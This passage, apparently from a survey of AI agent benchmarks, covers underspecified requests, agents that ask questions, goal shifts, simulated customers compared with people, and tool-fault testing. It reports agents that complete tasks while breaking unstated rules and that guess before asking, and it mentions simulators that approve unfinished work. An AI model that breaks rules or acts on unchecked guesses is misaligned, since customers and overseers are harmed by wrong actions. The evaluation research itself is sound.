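| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
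| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Scoring compliance separately from completion reveals a failure that a completion score alone would hide. When the instructions left out the constraints, agents finished slightly more tasks than with the complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule.

The zero is partly a result of how the test is built, though. The complete version of a scheduling task forbids the agent to open a protected "validation packet", and the tool's description warns that it exposes credentials. The version without constraints drops the ban and the warning, tells the agent to use any validation material that appears useful, and describes the packet as "complete". The scorer still counts opening the packet as a violation, even though an agent that opens it has followed its instructions. In Pu and colleagues' terms, this version is a new task. A fairer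 version would remove the ban but keep some sign of the risk, such as the original tool description, so that a careful agent would have a reason to ask.

Another problem with some versions that have a missing goal is that agents fail for sensibly asking what to do. In one, the request names an input file and lists what the agent must not do with it, but never asks for anything. Nobody answers questions in AM-Bench, so an agent that asks leaves the task incomplete.

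To allow for this, the researchers estimate how the agent would have done if its questions had been answered. They replace the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the same agent's average on the complete version. If *C* is 1 for a run with a question and 0 otherwise, *J* is the run's result, and *F* is the average on the complete version, the adjusted result is (1 − *C*) × *J* + *C* × *F*. This raises the success rate for missing goals from 12.5% to 36.6% but barely raises it for missing constraints, because agents seldom asked about rules they had no reason to suspect. The estimate is generous because it assumes that one question restores everything that was missing, and it ignores any violation the agent committed before asking.

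The models ranked differently when information was missing. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna led on the complete tasks but came fourth and fifth on the incomplete ones, with average success of 17.0% and 13.6%, compared with 24.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Adjusting for unanswered questions doesn't change this order, but it does change the order of the harnesses. NullClaw, in which agents asked questions in 26.6% of incomplete runs, moves from 2.3 points behind Codex to 6.4 points ahead. A team that tested harnesses only on clear tasks would not see this difference.

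### Whether agents notice that something is missing

In the experiments so far, an agent that never asks may have missed the gap or noticed it and gone ahead anyway. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents detect gaps separately from how they use the answers. The researchers had GPT-4o shorten 500 real bug reports from SWE-Bench Verified, removing detail but keeping the technical terms. Agents received the full report, the shortened report with no chance to ask questions, or the shortened report with a simulated user who had the full one.

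Asking questions raised the success rate by up to 74% relative to the shortened report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of its performance on full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B recovered 54%. But the researchers required the models to interact in this experiment. Without an instruction to ask, the models started working immediately, and even with encouragement most could not reliably tell a complete report from an incomplete one. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did well, at 89% and 84% accuracy. The gain from requiring questions is therefore at the upper end of what users would see if the agent had to notice the missing information itself.

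Two things make the comparison harder to interpret. The simulated user knew which files needed changing, information that was not in the original report, so an agent could learn more by asking than by reading the full version. These public faults may also have been in some models' training data. Vijayvargiya and colleagues observed Qwen 3 Coder supplying missing details from its own knowledge, which makes removing details look less harmful than it would be with a company's private code.

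### Scoring questions, assumptions and guesses

A final state alone can't separate an agent that worked out what the customer meant from one that got lucky. The scorer also needs to know what evidence the agent had and whether it asked before acting. For the two bottles, this scheme would work:

| Response | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Useful question | Asks which bottle she means before starting the return | Supply the answer, continue the run, score the outcome and subtract the cost of the question |
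| Needless question | Asks for an order number that a tool would return | Subtract the cost of the question |
| Reasonable assumption | She complains of rust, so the agent picks the steel bottle and tells her | Score the outcome with no deduction |
| Wrong guess | Returns the plastic bottle without any evidence | Subtract the cost of undoing it |
| Lucky guess | Returns the steel bottle without any evidence | Pair the case with its mirror image |

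A second case uses the same message and the same order, but she wants to return the plastic bottle. An agent that always picks the steel one succeeds in only one case, while an agent that asks which bottle she means can succeed in both. Averaging the two results removes the reward for luck, and no one has to judge the agent's reasoning.

The more harm a wrong guess would do, the surer an agent should be before it acts. Let *v* be the value of a correct return, *l* the loss from a wrong one, *k* the loss from asking a question and *p* the chance that the agent's best guess is right. Guessing is worth *p* × *v* − (1 − *p*) × *l* on average. Asking is worth *v* − *k* if the user answers and the agent then acts correctly, so asking is better when (1 − *p*) × (*v* + *l*) is greater than *k*.

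Suppose a correct return saves the shop 20 minutes, a wrong one takes 60 minutes to put right, and a question takes 2 minutes of the customer's time. With two equally likely bottles, guessing loses an average of 20 minutes (10 − 30 = −20), while asking saves 18. The agent should go ahead without asking only if its probability *p* of having the right bottle is above 1 − 2/80 = 97.5%. If the agent were only drafting a return for her to check, a mistake might take 2 minutes to fix instead of 60, and the threshold would fall to about 91%.

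Pu and colleagues provide data for evaluating a whole policy of asking questions. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different notes about the user's availability and counted its questions over 300 runs on MCP-Atlas. Their measure, the gain in performance divided by the number of questions, is 0.13 both with no note and with a note saying the user is very busy, so a team can't use it to choose between them. A team can choose by assigning a number of minutes to each question and subtracting the total from the time saved. The table below converts their gains into whole tasks, counting two half-finished tasks as one finished task, and again values a finished task at 20 minutes. The last three columns give the total minutes saved after subtracting the time spent on questions.

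| Note to the agent | Questions | Extra tasks | At 1 minute per question | At 2 minutes | At 7 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user is very busy | 124 | 50.1 | 878 | 754 | 134 |
| No note | 186 | 69.9 | 1,212 | 1,026 | 96 |
| The user is available | 241 | 71.4 | 1,187 | 946 | −259 |
| The user is waiting to answer | 266 | 76.8 | 1,270 | 1,004 | −326 |

At one minute per question, the agent should ask freely. At two minutes, the instructions work best with no note added, and at seven, the agent should ask only when it must. This is because the first questions add far more tasks than the later ones. Moving from "very busy" to no note adds 62 questions and 19.8 tasks, or about a third of a task per question. Moving from no note to "waiting to answer" adds 80 questions and only 6.9 tasks. These figures leave out the harm done by wrong guesses, which would favour asking more, and the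 delay while a task waits for an answer, which would favour asking less.

### Requirements that arrive over several turns

The agent doesn't always have to ask for missing details, because people often add them as they go. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into "shards", each with one piece of information, and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. One arithmetic problem begins, "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later turns reveal that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes.

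Across six kinds of task, including writing Python functions and database queries, average performance fell from 90% with the full instruction to 65% with shards. It fell for all 15 models and even in conversations of two turns. The models did worse with shards even though they often had several chances to answer, since each conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer.

The researchers' explanation is that models tended to propose a solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep their first answer when new details contradicted it. In the snowball problem, a model that answers before the last detail arrives will say three hours. Melting removes 8 snowballs an hour, which leaves a net gain of 12, so the right answer is 60/12 = 5 hours. Most of the loss in performance was in reliability. Across repeated simulations of the same task, the best results fell only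 a little, but the gap between the best and worst results grew considerably.

A control condition gives the model all the shards at once as a bulleted list. If the model succeeds there but fails when the shards arrive over several turns, the rewording did not cause the failure. Another variant adds a final turn that restates every requirement. This turn helps diagnose failures in agent tests, because an agent that succeeds only after the restatement had lost track of details it could otherwise have used.

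Laban and colleagues warn that their simulated conversations do not represent real ones. They think the true losses are probably larger, since their simulated user never goes off topic and always supplies everything eventually. That is plausible, but real users can also notice and correct a wrong assumption, which the simulated user isn't instructed to do. The strongest model they mention is Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, and the size of the effect on 2026 models is still an open question. Huang and colleagues' runs confirm that missing information still hurts newer models, but the agent never receives that information later, so the runs don't test whether it can revise an early answer.

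Agents face an extra difficulty that these text tasks don't include, which is that acting too early can change records. A model can withdraw a premature answer about snowballs without consequence, but an agent that issues a refund too soon has already changed the database by the time the customer mentions that she wanted store credit.

### Goals that change during a task

In Laban and colleagues' conversations, the user wants the same thing throughout. In a goal shift, the user starts to want something different, so the reference answer has to change too. Suppose Mei Davis asks to return her bottle and later says she would rather exchange the office chair. Since the shop won't do both for one order, the correct outcome depends on when she says it.

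| When she changes her mind | Correct outcome |
|---|---|
| Before the agent describes the refund | An exchange, and no return |
| After the description but before her yes | An exchange; the agent must not submit the return |
| After the agent has submitted the return | The return stands, and the agent explains why it can't do the exchange |

A fixed reference answer can be right for only one of these times. With one goal *g*, a test developer can work out the correct final state in advance from the initial state *s*<sub>0</sub>. After a shift to *g′*, the correct final state depends on *g′* and on the state *s*<sub>τ</sub> at the moment of the shift, which includes everything the agent has done by then. Two competent agents may work at different speeds and reach that moment in different states. Because a language model simulates the customer, even the same agent may receive the new request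 at a different point in each run.

Test developers have two ways around this. They can trigger the goal change with an event, such as the agent's request for confirmation, so that every run is in a similar state when it happens. Or they can save the database when the goal changes and have a program compute the correct outcome from that state. In both cases the scorer should look for stale actions, meaning steps toward the old goal after the user has dropped it. An agent that submits the return and then cancels it might restore the right final state, but the customer could already have received a confusing email.

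*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) extends τ²-Bench to test such changes. It has 315 tasks: 165 in retail, 100 in airline service and 50 in banking. The headline figure of 2,835 "task sequences" matches 315 tasks × 3 models × 3 runs, so it is a count of attempts, not separate cases. In each task, a simulated user works through an ordered list of goals, such as authentication, then transactions, then a dispute. The user has one of five personas, ranging from a polite customer who wants step-by-step help to a suspicious one who demands proof that the process is secure. The user moves to the next goal after four turns on the current one, after a helpful step, or when the agent asks whether there is anything else.

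The benchmark has four metrics:

- Task success rate is a weighted average, with 45% for correct actions, 30% for statements about the agent's behaviour that a run should satisfy, and 25% for conveying the required information.
- Tool use efficiency is 0.6 × *T* + 0.4 × *P*, where *T* is the share of calls that execute successfully and *P* the share with valid arguments.
- Tool-call redundancy is the share of calls that repeat an identical call within three turns, or that go beyond two calls to the same function in a batch.
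- Goal-shift recovery time counts the turns from the shift until the agent acknowledges the new goal, until it calls a relevant tool, and until it achieves the goal.

The paper's best-known result uses a recovery rate derived from the last metric. On the new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of shifts and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. The Gemini figure is doubtful because, according to the appendix, the researchers ran out of credits and did not measure its recovery on these tasks. The appendix's detailed table leaves that entry blank. For GPT-4o, the detailed figures are 90 shifts and 92.2% recovery. The main comparison covers these two models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current agents.

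A shift counts as recovered if the agent acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the customer to a human, even if it never achieves the goal or calls a relevant tool. An agent that correctly hands over a request it has no tool for therefore counts as failing to recover. On the same airline tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 79.2% of shifts, fewer than GPT-4o, but had a higher task success rate, 69.9% against 59.5%.

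The redundancy metric has a similar weakness. GPT-4o's redundancy rate on new retail tasks was 89.1%, of which 57.8 points came from repeated identical calls and 31.4 from the batch rule. The identical calls look wasteful, but the batch rule would also penalise the third call to a function when a customer asks about three orders, even though all three calls may be needed.

The printed example casts doubt on whether the shifts always happen as planned. Its two goals are to unlock a bank card and then to dispute a charge. The simulated customer asks for both in her first message, so there is no change of goal to detect. Later she asks about wire transfer limits, which aren't in the list of goals. The agent has no tool for that, so it transfers her to a human. This appears to be the right decision, but it would count against the agent.

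Many of the other shifts are probably more like a list of errands than a change of mind, since the user often moves on once the agent has helped or asked what else she needs. Rana and colleagues acknowledge that their users often signal the shift explicitly, and say they have not tested gradual drift or conflicting goals. A harder and more informative test would interrupt an unfinished task, withdraw part of the request, and leave some earlier details in force. For example, Mei Davis might cancel the return but still want any refund on the same credit card. The scorer would check that the return stopped, that the new request went through, and that the agent didn't ask for the card again.

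### Whether deleted text resembles real ambiguity

Critics can object that people don't write incomplete requests by composing a complete one and deleting a phrase, and some of the generated text supports this objection. When Pu and colleagues' model removed "horizontally centered" from the spreadsheet task, it left an instruction to make sure that all cell values "are in their cells", which a user is unlikely to write. An agent might ask about that sentence because it is odd, without noticing that the alignment is missing.

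Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested the objection by comparing their shortened fault reports with real ones that human annotators had judged underspecified. The real reports more often contained code, error messages, steps to reproduce the fault, links and unfinished sentences. An agent can use these details to work out what the person meant, but shortening the reports had removed them. On this evidence, deletion makes incomplete requests harder than they are in practice, although the researchers note that some real reports are just as vague.

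Other features of these tests make them easier than real use. The simulated user gives the missing detail when the agent asks, but a real customer may not remember which bottle leaked, may answer a different question, or may stop replying. Deleting a detail also leaves the rest of the request correct, whereas a real customer may confidently name the wrong order. It is therefore unknown whether the tests overstate or understate an agent's performance overall, and the answer may differ from one shop to the next.

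Vijayvargiya and colleagues had a good reason to use shortened reports. A real incomplete report comes without a verified complete version, so nobody can run the agent on both and measure the effect of the missing information. Pairs made by deletion allow that comparison, and they also help check whether a new prompt makes an agent ask more sensibly. To predict a success rate, the shop needs real incomplete requests and a record of what each customer turned out to want. Even a modest sample would show which details people omit and what clues they leave.

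The difference can determine whether a shop launches an agent. In the shop where 70% of requests are clear, the agent succeeds on 90% of those. Suppose it succeeds on 40% of shortened requests. If real unclear requests are equally hard, its overall success rate is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%. If real customers leave enough clues to raise its success rate on unclear requests to 70%, the overall rate is 84%. A shop that requires 80% would reject the agent at 75% and accept it at 84%.

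## Checking simulated users against people

In several of the tests described so far, a language model played the customer. If real customers are less helpful than the simulated ones, the agent's score is too high, and simulated runs alone can't show by how much. Two groups of researchers measured the difference by having people play the customers in τ-bench, the test that includes Mei Davis's return.

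### The same customers played by people and by models

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 451 paid participants in the US held 495 conversations, three for each of the 165 tasks. For each conversation, a participant read the customer's instruction, chatted with an agent running on GPT-5.2, and then rated the conversation in a survey. Thirty-one language models also played the same customers with the same agent.

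The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models simulating users, and reached 77.8% with the most favourable one. A shop that needed 70% could approve the agent based on that simulator and then find that it fell short with customers.

One task asks for the return of an air purifier. The participant identified himself with "Daiki Johnson 80273", didn't know which order it was in, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote polite, complete sentences and finished in three. The researchers group such differences into four dimensions:

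| Dimension | What it covers | People | A simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1, communication style | Length, politeness, variation | 15.3% of turns are polite; 29.0% have three words or fewer | GPT-4o: 49.0% and 1.0% |
| D2, information pattern | How much the user reveals, and how early | 2.6 identifiers, such as order numbers, per turn | UserLM-8B: 4.8 |
| D3, clarification | Doubt, certainty, questions to the agent | 7.3% of turns express uncertainty | GPT-4o: 14.6% |
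| D4, error reaction | Emotion, accusation, change of approach | 8.4% of turns change approach | GPT-4o: 19.1% |

A program counts these behaviours using word lists and text patterns, which makes D4 especially rough. For D4, the program counts emotion and changes of approach anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. The word "instead" counts as one sign of a changed approach, so a customer who asks for an exchange instead of a refund could be counted as reacting to an error.

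The comparison may also understate how messy people's conversations are. A language model screened the conversations and removed those in which the participant hadn't played the role properly, but a real shop has to serve confusing customers too. When the researchers checked 51 of its decisions, the model had rejected 6 of the 40 conversations they considered acceptable.

### Measuring the difference

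For each behaviour, the researchers compare the simulator's average *M* with the human average *H* using the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

Dice = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

The score is 100 when the two averages are equal. For GPT-4o's polite turns, it is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) = 47.6. A dimension's score is the mean of the scores for its behaviours.

Because Dice depends on the ratio of the averages, rare behaviours can have a large effect on the score. In a smaller comparison, people asked the agent what it meant in 0.8% of turns and GPT-5-mini never did, which gives a Dice score of 0. GPT-4o scored higher than that on politeness, even though it was polite three times as often as people were. Dice also ignores how customers differ. A simulator whose customers are all moderately polite can match a population in which half are effusive and half are curt.

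A separate measure, the expected calibration error, compares how often the agent succeeds. The researchers sort the tasks into five bins by the agent's average success across all simulators. If bin *b* holds *n*<sub>*b*</sub> of the *N* tasks, then

ECE = Σ<sub>*b*</sub> (*n*<sub>*b*</sub> / *N*) × |*p*<sub>sim</sub>(*b*) − *p*<sub>human</sub>(*b*)|,

where the two *p* terms are the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people.

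*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this measure, and two of its bins show why the measure is useful. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with Americans. On tasks where it succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded in 39.0% of conversations with Americans. The errors are 30.8 and 21.0 points, so the calibration error is 25.9 points if the two bins are weighted equally. The average success rates, 30% with the simulator and 34.9% with Americans, differ by only 4.9 points because the errors are in opposite directions and largely cancel out.

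The User-Sim Index in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* is the average of six scores out of 100: the four dimensions, 100 × (1 − ECE), and Eval, which measures how closely the model's survey ratings match people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored (45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3) / 6 = 76.0. Groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

Because calibration makes up only a sixth of the index, a simulated user with a higher score can be worse at predicting success rates. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 62.1 despite a calibration error of 0.339, or about 34 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an error of 0.081, as low as that between groups of people, but scored only 60.3 because its style was so unlike people's.

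This result also complicates the study's explanation for the high success rates, that simulators create an "easy mode" by volunteering details and tolerating mistakes. The explanation is plausible and fits the air purifier conversation. But a model can write very differently from people and still be about as difficult for the agent to deal with, so the study doesn't establish which behaviours inflate the score.

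### Automatic reward and human judgement

The success rates above come from τ-bench's automatic reward, which compares the final database and the agent's messages with the reference answer. Participants were about as likely to report success whether the program had marked a conversation as a failure or a success. They judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations marked as failures and 67% of those marked as successes. They judged the other 33% of those marked as successes unsuccessful or only partly successful.

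Some of this disagreement is legitimate on both sides. Participants could answer in the survey that the agent had failed because of a policy and had explained this clearly, and 81% of those conversations received the reward. If the shop's policy forbids a refund, the agent should refuse it, and the customer can still correctly report that she didn't get one. Customers also can't see the database, so if an agent sends Mei Davis's refund to the wrong card and tells her that everything is settled, she may report a success that the program correctly marks as a failure. Other disagreements probably come from faults in the tasks, or from acceptable outcomes that the reference answer doesn't include.

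The researchers call the reward "orthogonal" to the quality people perceive. That describes the numbers fairly, but it doesn't make the survey a better measure of whether a refund was correct. A shop needs both the reward and the survey, and it learns most by reading the conversations where the two differ.

Asking a language model to fill in the survey doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale. Its overall score was also too generous, though it judged task success slightly more strictly than people did. Part of the difference in human-likeness may come from the study's chat window, which showed participants some of the agent's reasoning and tool activity. Ordinary customers wouldn't see these details, which could make any agent seem mechanical. *GAUGE* (2026) found that simulated users also reported being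 satisfied with tasks the agent had failed, even with a simulator from another provider.

### Customers in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o as the agent throughout. They first changed only the simulated user, running all 115 retail tasks three times with each of four models. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that switched simulators between releases could mistake this nine-point difference for an improvement in its agent.

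To choose tasks for the comparison with people, the researchers ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then picked three tasks at each of the six success rates, from 0 to 5 out of 5. Participants in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of these 18 tasks. The researchers had removed names and personality traits from the instructions and asked participants to behave naturally.

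The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with Americans and 50% of those with simulated users, and the calibration error was 15.1 points. Simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, as in the two bins above. It also overestimated success on easier tasks for participants from all four countries.

How the researchers sorted the tasks explains some of this pattern. Simulation can only underestimate success at the 0% level and only overestimate it at the 100% level. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a simulated task will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup> = 0.33). Fresh runs with the same simulator would therefore probably also do better than 0% on the "hardest" tasks. Without such runs, it is unclear how much of the 30.8-point error comes from the simulator. The error at the 60%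 level is harder to attribute to sorting, because chance can push a task to that level from either side, but it too comes from only three tasks.

The differences between groups of Americans are less vulnerable to this objection, since every group faced the same 18 tasks:

| Self-reported English | Ages 18–34 | Ages 35–54 | Ages 55+ | All ages | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 49.2% | 52.2% | 52.1% | 50.6% | 11.7 |
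| African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 39.9% | 33.4% | 39.4% | 20.3 |

The difference between dialects remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Agents took the right action with wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), compared with 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English. The gap in success grew from 8 points among the youngest participants to 19 among the oldest, although the oldest group included only 22 AAVE speakers. The study shows that a simulator can be nearly twice as inaccurate for one group of customers as for another, but it can't show whether wording itself caused the failures, because all the speakers of Standard American English were White and all the AAVE speakers were Black.

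Participants aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria had success rates of 46.2%, 43.5% and 43.7%. The differences between countries were not statistically significant. Calibration errors ranged from 15.6 points in Kenya to 18.9 in India, compared with 13.0 for young American speakers of Standard English.

### Where the studies agree and differ

| | *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* | Seshadri and colleagues |
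|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Tasks compared with people | All 165, retail and airline | 18 retail tasks, chosen by difficulty |
| People | 451 in the US | About 40 in most groups, in four countries |
| Simulators compared with people | 31 | GPT-4o |
| Task difficulty based on | Average over all simulators | Five runs with GPT-4o |
| Success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% in the US |
| Success with simulators | Usually higher, up to 77.8% | 50% |

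The success rates of 63.6% and 45.2% can't be used to compare the two groups of participants, because the agents and tasks were different. Both studies found that simulated customers were too polite and that the choice of simulator changed the result. Simulators were too wordy in the larger study, but in the other one GPT-4o wrote 13.4 words per turn, close to people's 11 to 15. The larger study mostly found inflated success rates, while Seshadri and colleagues found errors in both directions. Task selection may explain this difference, since simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks and their sample gave those tasks as much weight as any others.

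The main difficulty in interpreting both studies is that participants were acting out someone else's wishes. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator, matched for difficulty. They blamed the user alone for 28 of the human failures and 18 of the simulated ones, and the agent alone for 11 and 22 respectively. This could mean that people introduce confusion that simulators leave out, though some of that confusion may come from the experiment. A participant who overlooks the second item in an instruction fails the task, whereas a real customer who doesn't mention a second item may not want to return it. The studies could therefore make people seem harder to serve than customers are. They could also make people seem easier to serve, because participants have no money at stake and have all the correct details on the screen.

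Neither study tested people with more than one agent. In the larger one, the researchers reran five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the simulators' ranking by User-Sim Index stayed largely the same. But they compared those runs with people who had talked to GPT-5.2, so they could not test calibration for the new agent. Both studies also inherit τ-bench's faulty tasks and scoring. Giving people and simulators the same tasks makes the comparison fairer, but a faulty task may still affect a person differently from a model that follows its instructions exactly.

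### Prompts, personas and trained users

A simulator told to behave more like a person can improve in ways people notice without making better predictions. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* tested this on 50 tasks with GPT-5-mini, using a prompt that asked it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. Polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% found in people. But uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, when people's rate was 6%, and emotional turns fell from 1.3% to 0.7% despite the instruction to show frustration. The calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29 and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. A test of one prompt on 50 tasks can't rule out that a better prompt would work.

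Seshadri and colleagues had mixed results too. Limiting politeness reduced the calibration error by 6.2 points for Indian participants and by 4.9 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator a local name and city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India and increased it by 8.6 for Kenya. Some of these changes may be due to chance. Eleven of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level after the politeness prompt, which the researchers take as a sign of sensitivity to the prompt. But a task with a true success rate of 50% would have a different number of successes in a second set of five runs about three times in four, even if nothing had changed.

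Hand-written difficult customers aren't necessarily realistic either. On retail tasks, *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) reports index values of 72.0 for the default simulator, 66.6 for an emotional customer, and 79.6 for one who writes in fragments. An emotional customer may still be useful for finding weaknesses in an agent, but not for estimating how often customers will succeed.

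Training a model on human conversations seems more promising than prompting one, though the first results on τ-bench were poor. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* includes four small models trained to imitate users or to sound human, which scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent instead of playing the user. The agent succeeded less often with each of the four models than with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following complex instructions, not to greater realism.

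*AutoSim* (2026), one of several newer projects that report progress, studied people searching for information in conversation. The default simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for people, and a classifier could still tell simulated sessions from real ones after every change to the prompt. The classifier's score (the chance that it ranks a random simulated session as more artificial than a random real one) never fell below 0.85, where guessing would score 0.5. Training the model's weights closed the remaining gap.

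Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on human conversations, users' own reports of what they were thinking, and 13 awkward behaviours, such as judging the agent by a standard they never mention. On τ-bench, they report that the agent succeeded in 63.6% of runs with people as customers and 82.4% to 84.4% with leading general models. With purpose-built simulators, the rate came within 10.3 points of the human figure. The size of this improvement is uncertain because the paper names GPT-5.5 as the agent, but 63.6% is exactly the rate that the earlier study measured with GPT-5.2. If the human figure comes from that study, the higher rates with general models may partly reflect a stronger agent rather than easier customers. Agents trained with the new simulator also did better with nine other user models, but all nine were simulated.

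*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) provides a more direct test by replaying 483 of the earlier study's human conversations with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers' method turns a recorded conversation into instructions for imitating that user. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the simulator, the agent's success rate under this method differed from its rate with people by 12 points, compared with 21 for the plain simulator and over 30 for two other persona methods. With Llama 3.1 8B, however, the plain simulator was off by 21 points and the new method by more than 30. They recommend testing outcomes directly, because a more human-like persona can make the task harder or the simulated customer less cooperative than real customers are.

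*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes a sequel to UserLM-8B. The model's developers say that a significant gap to real users remains, and they have trained and tested it only on chatbot conversations. Simulating a shop's customers, who have order numbers to find and refunds at stake, would be a new test for it.

### Checks before trusting a simulator

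Checks on simulators can miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in a simulator, such as changing the user's goal, ending the conversation early or favouring one agent. Three existing sets of checks each detected only five or six, and none detected the favouritism. Their combined scores were even higher for simulators that had been told to accept broken work. The researchers' own checks detected all ten faults, which might be expected because the same people designed the faults and the checks. None of the six simulators they then compared was best at all three of ranking agents, matching users as a group and matching individual users, so the right choice depends on the purpose.

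For a shop that wants to use a simulated customer, these checks would cover the main risks:

1. Have people complete a sample of tasks from every domain, both easy and hard, with the same agent, tools and scorer. Include real customers' own requests if possible, since they don't have to act out an instruction.
2. Compare success rates by difficulty as well as overall, and sort the tasks using different runs from the ones being compared.
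3. Allow for chance. With 20 human conversations in each of five bins and a true success rate near 50%, even a perfect simulator would show a calibration error of about 0.09, because the average chance error in a bin is 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20). A second group of people provides a practical baseline. (How to use a small human sample to correct the simulated score is a separate step.)
4. Calculate the results separately for groups of customers who write differently, and collect more conversations where a group is too small to judge.
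5. Read failed conversations and record whether the agent or the user caused the failure. If the simulator revealed its hidden instruction, changed its goal or played the agent, exclude the run and report how many there were.
6. Repeat the test with a simulator from another provider. If two versions of the agent change places, people should decide between them.
7. Plant a few faults in the simulator, including one that makes it approve unfinished work, and confirm that the checks detect them.
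8. Use one set of human conversations to adjust the simulator and another to test it, and repeat the comparison whenever the simulator's model or prompt changes. A new agent needs its own comparison with people, because customers may respond to it differently.

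## Testing tool faults, irrelevant context and hostile inputs

In most of the tests described so far, the tools always work and return nothing meant to mislead the agent. A real shop's order system may time out, return only part of a record or surround the useful line with irrelevant ones. It also holds text written by strangers, a few of whom may want to misuse the agent.

Test developers can add such disturbances at random, search for the ones that do the most harm, or have an attacker revise them until they work. The resulting success rate means something different for each method.

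| Source of the disturbances | What the success rate describes | Value for predicting deployment |
|---|---|---|
| A random draw at a set rate | An average over faults at that rate | Good, if the rate and the faults match real ones |
| A search for the most harmful noise | Performance under stress | Limited, and only after reweighting |
| An attacker who adapts to the defence | How far one attacker got with a certain amount of access and effort | None by itself, because real attackers adapt too |

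### Random faults

Netflix's engineers deliberately caused failures in their running systems to check that the service would survive them, a practice known as chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) applies this practice to agents. At each tool call, a program randomly makes the tool work normally, return an error such as a timeout, or return altered data. Each fault has a label showing whether a retry can help, as it can after a timeout but not after the provider has suspended the account. At the medium setting, 15% to 20% of calls fail.

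Gupta ran 20 tasks with two agent designs. ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, lost 7.5% of its reliability at the medium setting. Reflexion, which also reviews its own failures, lost 10%. ReAct recovered from 38 of the 47 faults it encountered, and Reflexion from 35 of 52. Gupta suggests that reflection may amplify faults, but a difference this small could be due to chance. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are several generations old, so the method is more useful today than the figures.

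*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) points out that longer tasks are more likely to hit at least one fault. If each call fails independently with probability λ, a task with *n* calls hits a fault with probability 1 − (1 − λ)<sup>*n*</sup>. At a fault rate of 10% per call, a return with three calls has a 27% chance of hitting a fault, and a task with 20 calls has an 88% chance. An agent may therefore fail more often on long tasks only because it hits more faults.

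Real faults also tend to cluster. If 1% of calls fail independently, about 18% of 20-call tasks will have at least one failed call. If the same 1% all fail during one short outage, far fewer tasks are affected, but the retries in those tasks fail too. A shop that wants to use its logs should therefore count affected conversations as well as failed calls.

Tests with random faults can still be repeatable. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators* computes a seed from details such as the task, the trial and the step number. The seed fixes where the faults occur, so competing systems can face matched conditions. The conditions match less closely once two agents make different calls, because a fault at step 4 may affect an order lookup for one and a refund for the other.

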